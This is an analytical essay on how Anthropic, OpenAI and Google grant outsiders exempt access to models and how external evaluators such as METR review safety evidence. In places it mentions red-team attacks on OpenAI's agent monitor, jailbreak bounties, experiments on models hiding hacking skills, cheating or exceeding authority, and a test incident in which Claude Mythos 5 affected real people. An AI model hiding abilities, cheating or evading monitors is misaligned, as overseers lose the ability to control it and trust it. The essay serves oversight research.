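One of OpenAI's three arguments for releasing a model that reaches its High capability threshold is that the people with access can be trusted. OpenAI suggests supporting this argument with identity checks, existing customer relationships, and measures to stop banned users from opening new accounts. It could also vary fine-tuning access, the release of weights, and rate limits, which set how much each customer can use the model.

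OpenAI lists several ways to test whether a model's refusals work, including attacks by experts and bounties for jailbreaks. The only test it suggests for whether users can be trusted is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse, which would expose an untrustworthy user only after that person had used the model.

Google makes an exception for small groups of trusted testers, but it relaxes only its own assessment of the model and does not mention lifting filters. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026, only selected users had access to the model. Google does not appear to have published how it chose them or whether their version had fewer filters. It also does not appear to have a public programme where outsiders can apply for exemptions.

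### Programmes for cybersecurity

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak Access, has two tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
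| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on Astra and other models, and use of special cybersecurity models |

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan, to verify their identity, and to protect their account with a physical security key. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and aims to decide within two days. All of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos, so an independent bug hunter can now apply for a model whose first version went to only about 50 organisations.

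Higher tiers require much more vetting. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house testing team must document its company's security programme and show the team's expertise, for example through professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

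OpenAI verifies each business, then decides whether it is suitable. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, customers also need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of its special models, and must normally send their API requests from approved internet addresses.

Both companies warn that approved users will still get some refusals, even for permitted work. Anthropic's programme changes only its cybersecurity filters, so a user with Specialized Access is still subject to the ordinary biology filters. At every tier, Anthropic also prohibits activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks (overwhelming a system with traffic).

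Anthropic generally requires users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though customers with an existing exemption can keep that exemption. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove a customer that uses its exemption to serve clients without separate approval.

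OpenAI has been slower to widen access to Astra than it planned. In September 2026, it said that Daybreak Blue customers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions after the initial group of testers. Three months later, Blue customers still have the standard safeguards, and only Red customers get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduced refusals to Blue customers.

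This delay also affects anyone who wants to check OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI measured its published hacking scores using the access it planned to give Daybreak Blue customers, so a Blue customer who repeated the tests now would probably get lower scores.

Anthropic started with a smaller group and has since expanded it. In April 2026, it gave selected companies the unreleased Mythos model to help them prepare their defences, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). This scheme, Project Glasswing, had roughly 50 initial partners. They had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August, the company added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and launched a $35 million fund for open-source security, according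 to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026).

### Programmes for biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people in other fields could use it while the company refined its filters. By August the company was redirecting about 85% fewer biology requests, with the biggest drop in health and classroom questions. It still redirected professional work in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

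In those areas, honest and dishonest requests can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. A better filter can't tell such requests apart if they don't reveal what the person intends. The company can get some of the missing information by checking who is asking, where they work and why they need the model.

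Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists a version of Mythos with filters suited to professional research. R&D World reported that the program was open by invitation to selected US organisations in September. Researchers can now apply.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations and lists approved uses including vaccine development, public-health work and biosecurity research. An applicant must have a biology research purpose that fits its institution's mission, controls against malicious insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

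OpenAI reserves the right to end access to protect "the safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business". A customer who follows every safety rule could still lose access if OpenAI ends it to protect its business.

OpenAI also describes a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. The program allows more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

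### Credits for AI researchers

The programmes for people who study AI models don't lift filters. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a programme that gives safety and alignment researchers $1,000 in API credits for standard models. It doesn't give them access to unreleased models or exempt them from the Usage Policy, even for jailbreak research. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a similar offer of up to $1,000 for publicly available models. If OpenAI bans a researcher because of an experiment, the researcher has to appeal like any other user.

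Free credits are still useful, especially to a student with no budget. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, $1,000 pays for 20 million tokens, or 20,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, before counting the cost of the questions. But if an experiment with an AI agent used a million output tokens per attempt, the same money would cover only 20 attempts.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers scientists who use Claude as a tool up to $50,000 in credits per project, 50 times the usual grant for safety researchers.

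Anthropic describes two other routes for people who test its safeguards. A bug bounty pays researchers to find jailbreaks while the filters are on. The other route is an exemption from the Usage Policy for people who already work closely with an Anthropic employee. The employee has to start the approval process, so a researcher without a contact at the company can't apply. Anthropic doesn't say whether this exemption switches off any classifier guards or only stops Anthropic from penalising the account.

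Researchers who test jailbreaks without an exemption may end up studying a more restricted model. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. It has not published how it assesses accounts, but a researcher who repeatedly tries to break the filters could easily look like an attacker. The researcher might then measure how Astra responds to suspicious accounts and mistake this for how it responds to everyone.

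### A bank, a laboratory and a doctoral student

A bank's security team fits the cybersecurity programmes well because it defends systems that the bank owns and can prove who it is and who authorised its work. Anthropic's Defense Access would cover its daily tasks, and a specialist team that attacks the bank's own systems could apply for Red Team Access. The bank would need Specialized Access only for work such as testing the infrastructure that moves money between banks. It could make similar requests under Daybreak Blue and Red.

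A vaccine laboratory also has a clear route to an exemption. Both companies want to support medical research, and OpenAI names vaccine development as an approved use. An established laboratory probably has much of the required oversight already, because its staff handle dangerous material. A small start-up might struggle to show the same controls. Even an exempt laboratory would get refusals if its questions came too close to weapons work.

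None of the published programmes has a tier for a doctoral student studying when models deceive their users, but many such experiments don't need one. The student could place a model in a fictional office, give it a reason to hide a mistake, and see whether it tells the truth. Filters for biology and hacking should rarely interfere.

They would interfere if the student tested whether a model hides its hacking skills or cheats on a security task. The student could apply for Defense Access as an individual, but would have to present the project as security work, and approval would not cover exploit development.

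OpenAI's monitoring of Astra could cause more trouble. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its authority, and an API task stops if the monitor detects a possible violation. A student studying such behavior would therefore lose the experiment just as the behavior appeared. Daybreak reduces refusals of cybersecurity requests, but OpenAI does not mention a research exemption from this monitor.

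Anthropic has also restricted a technique that could help the student. Since the release of Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't edit Claude's side of an earlier exchange while keeping the record of its thinking. Anthropic made the change to stop competitors from copying its models' abilities. But a researcher might want to make such an edit, for instance to insert a lie into the conversation and see whether Claude corrects it later.

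### The case for choosing defenders

The criteria favour defence over research into the model itself. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" when it reviews Daybreak applications. On its form for subsidised access, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, it asks what the organisation protects. In the October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic wrote that its programme "is built for defense" and that organisations whose main business is something else might not qualify.

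Giving defenders access first makes sense because a model that can find unknown flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and early access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable model. The flaws that Glasswing's partners found are solid evidence of that benefit. OpenAI accepts that fewer safeguards increase the risk of both misuse and misalignment, but considers access for defenders "crucial to accelerating and automating cyber defense", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

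OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would stop some organisations from repairing weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that releasing the same abilities without suitable safeguards could make attackers more effective.

This explains why a bank should come before a curious member of the public, but not why there is no tier for people who study models. The student's project is less dangerous than the bank's, because the student doesn't need working exploits. A more likely explanation is that the benefits of studying models are harder to count. A security team can report how many flaws it repaired, while a study of deception may take a year and find nothing. Security teams are also paying customers, so the companies have a commercial reason to build programmes for them first.

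### When a company chooses its critics

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders have the best tools. A security firm without access may lose business to one that has it. Selective access also creates a conflict of interest in research on the models themselves, because the company decides who gets the access needed to find flaws in its product.

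Even if a company never rejects anyone for being critical, its staff may choose people they know, and those people may soften their conclusions because they want access to the next model. Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators is the clearest example of this risk. The published terms don't provide for an independent appeal against a refusal, though Anthropic lets applicants to its cybersecurity programme try again after seven days.

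An outside finding can also do a company a lot of harm. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The company later said the government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has since trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

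The Amazon finding led to a better filter but also caused Anthropic to lose the use of two products for a time. That loss might make a company more cautious about whom it helps to look for flaws. The episode also shows that companies don't have sole control over who qualifies. Anthropic has since coordinated with the US government on which organisations may use Mythos. A foreign university that satisfies the company could still have to wait for the government.

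Outside bodies could take over part of the vetting. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for the biologists they employ, since they already check and supervise them. The AI company would screen outputs and look for suspicious patterns of use. The paper argues that both are needed, because an identity check can't detect gradual misuse, and monitoring can't establish who was responsible unless the company knows its users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) also recommends tiers of access, as a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

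Both proposals concern biology, but a university could vouch for a researcher who studies deception in the same way. The company would no longer need to know the student personally. It would still decide whether studying deception was an acceptable purpose, so vouching would solve only part of the problem unless an outside body also had a say in that decision.

### The university group's request for fewer filters

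Whether an outside research group can get filters lifted depends mainly on what it wants to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI decide at their own discretion whether to grant exemptions, and Google's framework does not mention exemptions.

Biology offers the best chance of an exemption. The group could apply to OpenAI through its university and describe its project as biosecurity research, preferably with a biologist on the team. OpenAI may still block direct questions about weapons, so the group would have to avoid them. It could instead use harmless-looking laboratory problems like those OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

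To test hacking, the group could set up its own deliberately vulnerable computers, which it would clearly have permission to attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept applications from organisations for defensive work, and Anthropic lists universities as eligible. The group would probably get no further than the lowest tier, because Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access are designed for professional testers and OpenAI limits Daybreak Red to businesses. It would then be unable to test exploit development on Claude or use Astra with fewer refusals.

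Even the lowest tier would let the group run a valuable test of how much the safeguards affect GPT-6 Sol's scores. OpenAI lets approved API customers choose standard or reduced refusals for each request, so the group could run the same task under both settings. Any consistent difference in the scores would come from the safeguards, because the model would be the same. Some refusals would remain under the reduced setting, so the higher score would be only a lower bound on what the model could do. The group would first have to confirm that OpenAI accepted this as authorised security work.

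The group would need a special agreement for deception research. It could propose a fixed set of tests in a single logged workspace, with a few named users and no access to exploit development or weapons-related biology. Anthropic and OpenAI can already set up such a workspace, since both can limit an exemption to particular users and projects. The group would also need to ask OpenAI to let the misalignment monitor record suspicious behavior without stopping the task, at least inside an isolated test environment. OpenAI ran its own safeguards this way when it tested whether Astra would cheat.

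## Outside testing and review of safety evidence

Outsiders can check a company's claims about a dangerous model by testing the model, which means giving it tasks and recording what it does, or by reviewing the company's results and arguments to judge whether its conclusions follow from them. The university group's fifth request, to read the unredacted safety evidence, would let the group do this kind of review.

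Neither kind of access includes the other, and a reviewer with only one can easily reach the wrong conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. A reviewer who knew only what was in the report might have thought the model more dangerous than it was.

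Reviewing evidence is also safer than testing a model, because it can't cause an accident like the one described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations during a UK government test.

### What the companies have promised

The three frameworks promise different amounts of testing and review.

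| Company | Testing the model | Reviewing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will work with third parties if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, "when available and feasible" | May ask independent experts for an opinion |
| Google | "May engage" outside actors where appropriate | No separate promise found |
| Anthropic | Will report evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" | "Will complete a full external review process" if a Risk Report covers a model over the AI research threshold and is significantly redacted |

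OpenAI uses the word "will", but it decides for itself whether deeper testing is warranted, whether a suitable tester is available and whether there is enough time. It could therefore release a High model without any outside testing and still comply with its framework. Google promises less, since the word "may" doesn't commit it to anything.

Anthropic's promise on testing is no firmer than OpenAI's. Its promise on review is the only one of these that the company could clearly break, because it requires a specific action in a defined situation. Anthropic's leaders and its oversight body decide whether that situation has arisen, but they must apply a written definition.

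The companies have also made promises outside their frameworks. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could honour that pledge by working with one evaluator of its choice on a narrow set of questions.

### Anthropic's review procedure

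Anthropic must arrange a review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it is over the AI research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions from the public version.

A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) decides that it is. Management therefore can't prevent a review by calling the redactions minor if the Trust disagrees. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, although that review can be private. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if they think the public version hides too much.

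The definition misses evidence that Anthropic never put in a report, because it counts only redactions. The February report drew on internal test suites, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic had summarised without publishing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. Under the current policy, a reviewer must at least consider whether the full report contains enough information, but a report with little information and few redactions might never reach a reviewer.

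Once a review is required, it should go as follows:

1. Anthropic chooses one or more reviewers, consults its board and gets the Trust's approval.
2. It sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It can send different sections to different reviewers, as long as somebody outside sees each section.
3. It removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic specifies that it won't withhold information from reviewers merely because it is sensitive or might leak.
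4. It asks for public comments within 30 days and expects to spend some time answering questions.
5. The reviewers publish their opinion of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions.

Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company, though friendship doesn't disqualify a reviewer.

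Reviewers can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also say whether the public redactions fairly balance the company's interests and society's. This duty is valuable because ordinary readers can't judge a redaction without knowing what was removed.

These are good terms for reading documents, but they don't include access to the model. A reviewer who doubts a test result can ask Anthropic about it but has no right to rerun the test. When a model passes the threshold that Anthropic associates with the fastest growth in danger, the policy may give outsiders a fuller report, but it doesn't entitle them to query the model.

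The outside review doesn't currently delay Anthropic's decisions, so a reviewer's objections could arrive after the company has acted. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board, and they make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

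Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party check about once a year on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The check could show that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but it won't cover whether the report was right.

### Whether a review has followed the November crossing

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold. As of 23 November, the latest review of Anthropic on METR's list of its own publications was from 5 November. METR may be working on a review that it has not yet published, or another organisation may have begun one.

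Anthropic is not yet late, because the duty to get a review depends on a Risk Report and the next one is not due until mid-February 2027. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and the last came out in mid-August. If a reviewer received the next report around mid-February and took the full 30 days, the review would become public in March, four months after the announcement.

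It's less clear that the next report must have a review at all. "Highly capable" describes a model, while Anthropic based its announcement on its overall pace and on models it expects to build. On a very literal reading, it could argue that none of the models in the next report has crossed the threshold. But in the policy's plans for this threshold, Anthropic says it will publish Risk Reports "subject to external review", with no condition about redactions. Skipping the review would be hard to reconcile with that plan.

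METR's past reviews suggest that 30 days is optimistic. METR published two reviews of the August report, one nearly ten weeks after the report came out and the other nearly twelve. These delays aren't directly comparable with the 30-day limit, which starts when the reviewer receives the report and may not have applied because Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed. But the later review, published on 5 November, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. A review published almost four months after the date it covers is of limited use if the company's models are improving at twice their old speed.

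### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's largest piece of work at Anthropic was its study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of work for one person. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

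METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It worked entirely from records and conversations, so this was a review rather than a test. The review went much deeper than Anthropic's policy requires, because METR saw raw data as well as the company's own account.

The scores of unreleased models were among the most useful evidence. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When unreleased models are included, the scores fit much less well with the explanation that the recent gains came from one big jump at Claude Mythos, with ordinary progress before and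 after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who had seen only the public models could explain the gains that way.

METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could put models the company never released on the same timeline as the others. Outsiders who rely on launch dates would place the company's progress too late and miss some of it.

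METR could also compare the private August Risk Report with the public one. The public version put the speedup below a factor of 2, though Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

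Both versions are defensible summaries of the same uncertain estimate. But the number in Anthropic's threshold is 2, and readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its own staff did. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

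The interviews were less conclusive. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those polls little weight because researchers who write code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

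### What the redactions removed

Under the terms of this work, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a statement. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

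According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers mainly have the benchmark trend, which is sensitive to how METR analysed it. Other analysis choices gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Unlike its readers, METR could weigh those alternatives against what it had seen inside the company.

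The redactions matter a great deal for judging whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which is double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled, from 1 to 2. AI would then account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. The threshold would be about 2.4, so a pace of 2 would fall short. If AI were responsible for the whole increase, the pace without it would be 1, and a pace of 2 would exactly meet the threshold.

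This is only rough arithmetic, and the threshold also counts progress that Anthropic expects. But it shows that the result can depend on a figure that METR called substantially uncertain and that rests partly on secret evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work. After reading the published version alongside the policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted by Mowshowitz).

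Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the missing details had commercial value and that rivals could use them to speed up their own research. This is a serious argument from a company that thinks AI progress is dangerously fast, but it is also very convenient. Almost any good evidence about why one company's research is accelerating would help a competitor, so the same argument could justify redacting nearly everything relevant to this threshold.

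Anthropic also limited the work in other ways. It could decline individual requests for information, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's leaders often present the company's safety research as a reason for it to stay at the frontier, so outsiders would want to know how that computing power is divided.

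Redaction terms have varied from one METR project to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. They had no evidence beyond the internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The section they reviewed takes up more than 60 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

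On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in the company's offices. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to the same report, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

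METR published its November assessment after that announcement, but the broader right to redact anything non-public still applied. Its next assessment should show how much difference the new terms make. For example, METR might be able to publish estimates of algorithmic progress, since they don't obviously belong to any of the categories Сизов mentions. But if Anthropic interprets "model architectures" broadly, METR might not be able to publish them.

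### The public record of outside tests

METR also tests models directly. It published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In October it reported on a separate exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

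Government testers have had trouble finishing their work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. Later that year, the institute ran short of time and could not complete its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model.

Less information is available about Google. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google said it had given the UK institute early access and had obtained independent assessments from companies including Apollo Research, but the announcement did not include their results. The best-known outside results for Gemini 4 are Artificial Analysis's rankings, which compare general ability and aren't designed to find dangers.

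| Tester | What it examined | Time | Depth of access | Publication terms | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Speed of AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | About 11 weeks | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Models improving about twice as fast as before |
| METR | Automated research section of the August Risk Report, covering models as of 15 July | Part of the same project | Private version of the report and other internal data | The same | Low risk, but threshold plausibly crossed |
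| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | Three weeks | Attacks on the monitoring system from inside OpenAI | Unclear | Several new weaknesses |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Could not verify the final configuration |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra before release | Limited, exact length unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Could not finish testing how well Astra can be monitored as an agent |
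| UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others | Gemini 3 | Unclear | Early access for the institute | Unclear | None in the launch announcement |

The table has more gaps for model tests than for document reviews. METR insists on stating the terms of its work, including who could redact what. Without those terms, a reader can't tell whether a tester found nothing because the model was safe or because the tester had too little time. "The UK institute tested this model" could mean a few days with the public version or several weeks with the safeguards off.

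### The charge that voluntary testing is weak

Critics of these arrangements think the companies keep too much control. Transformer complained that the institute couldn't confirm GPT-5.5 was safe to release, and that OpenAI wouldn't have had to listen if the institute had found a problem. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that the model was safe.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

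The charge about independence has some basis. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rule against close personal relationships wouldn't exclude those friendships. One member of the team that studied Anthropic's acceleration had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work.

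METR's published reviews are evidence against capture, because a captured reviewer would probably have been less critical. METR said that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic's August wording understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic's redactions in November hid most of the best evidence. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of the company's models for the project. It also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, and readers can't know whether that has ever led it to soften its criticism.

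Staffing is a weaker objection than it was. Two and a half people is very few for a company of Anthropic's size, but METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It can hire more people, but companies would have to give them access.

Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't dismiss those inspectors or call off part of an inspection, but Anthropic called off the check on its computing power. METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, though it can embarrass the company, which may matter while Anthropic is selling shares to the public.

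Anthropic writes in its policy that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review, so it is treating the practice as an experiment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, likewise reports that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to do some of this evaluation, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that access is of limited use without expert evaluators and repeatable tests. A company that promised a rigorous audit of its most advanced models might not find anyone able to perform one.

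The lack of standards explains why Anthropic can't guarantee that a review will be good, but a company doesn't need standards to promise a tester a minimum number of days, a version of the model without refusals, or a short list of permitted redactions. In October, Anthropic gave up its veto and narrowed its redaction rights without waiting for a standards body. It could write the same terms into the Responsible Scaling Policy and extend them to models over its biological and chemical thresholds, which currently don't need an outside review no matter how much of the report Anthropic redacts.

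The argument is even weaker for OpenAI, which promises testing only when it is "available and feasible", so a shortage of testers reduces what the company has to do. A firm that wanted more testing could fix the shortage, for example by booking testers months ahead or leaving time for them in its release schedule. OpenAI chose the release date, which was less than four weeks after its warning about Astra.

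### The university group's request for the full evidence

The university group wants to read the passages that Anthropic has blacked out. Of the three companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's requires that someone outside the company see such material, and only in the situation described above. The group can't appoint itself to that role, but it can ask Anthropic to consider it for the role or write to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve reviewers and can call for a review that the policy wouldn't otherwise require.

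A university group is a good candidate reviewer in some respects. Its income doesn't depend on AI companies, and academics build their reputations partly by finding faults in other people's arguments. The group would need to show experience of testing for dangerous abilities, which rules out many departments that study AI without working directly with models. It would do better to ask to review one section of a report than the whole, since Anthropic can now divide a review among several specialists.

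A large university could have trouble meeting the rules on conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and a university might acquire one without its researchers knowing if its endowment bought shares after Anthropic went public. The ban on personal ties also applies to everyone above the reviewers in the reporting chain. Anthropic wrote that rule for organisations like METR, which have a few layers of management, but in a university the chain could run through a dean to the president.

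A successful applicant would sign a confidentiality agreement and have 30 days for the review, with some help from Anthropic staff. It could then tell the public whether the withheld evidence supports the company's conclusions, which nobody can judge from the published version. It could not publish that evidence, so other academics would have to trust its judgement, as they now have to trust METR's. It would have to make a separate request to check a suspicious result on the model itself.

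If Anthropic turned it down, the group could still do useful work on the public reports. METR objected to the February survey's sample size and question wording, and a careful outsider can often spot such problems from a good summary. The group could also publish a list of the redactions that prevent it from reaching a conclusion and send it to whoever gets the full text. Anthropic's reviewers have to say whether the redactions affect their disagreements with the report, and they would find a specific question from outside harder to ignore than a general complaint about secrecy.

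OpenAI and Google would each decide whether to involve the group. OpenAI can ask independent experts for an opinion on its safety evidence, so the group could offer one on a subject it knows well, such as whether a test for deception measures what OpenAI thinks it does. The group should agree on publication terms before it sees any evidence, because an opinion that only OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads might improve a decision but wouldn't inform the public.

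## Whether access should narrow as capability rises

A company could refuse all five of the university group's requests on principle, with an argument like this:

1. Misuse or theft does more harm as models become more capable.
2. Each outsider with deep access adds a chance of a leak or an accident.
3. The value of outside research doesn't grow as fast as the harm.

So the more capable a model is, the less access outsiders should have to it.

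The three companies' frameworks contain only parts of this argument. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft also supports it, with advice to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. But RAND and the companies were mainly concerned with theft. Their advice justifies turning a researcher away only if the research is worth less than the risk it adds, which they don't try to show.

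### Whether a leak does more harm

Companies define their danger thresholds by the harm a model could do, so the theft or leak of a model over a higher threshold could do more damage. This is clearest for the weights and less clear for some of the group's other requests. Someone who steals the activations from one study can't use them to run the model, and if a leaked Risk Report exposes a weak safeguard, the company can repair it.

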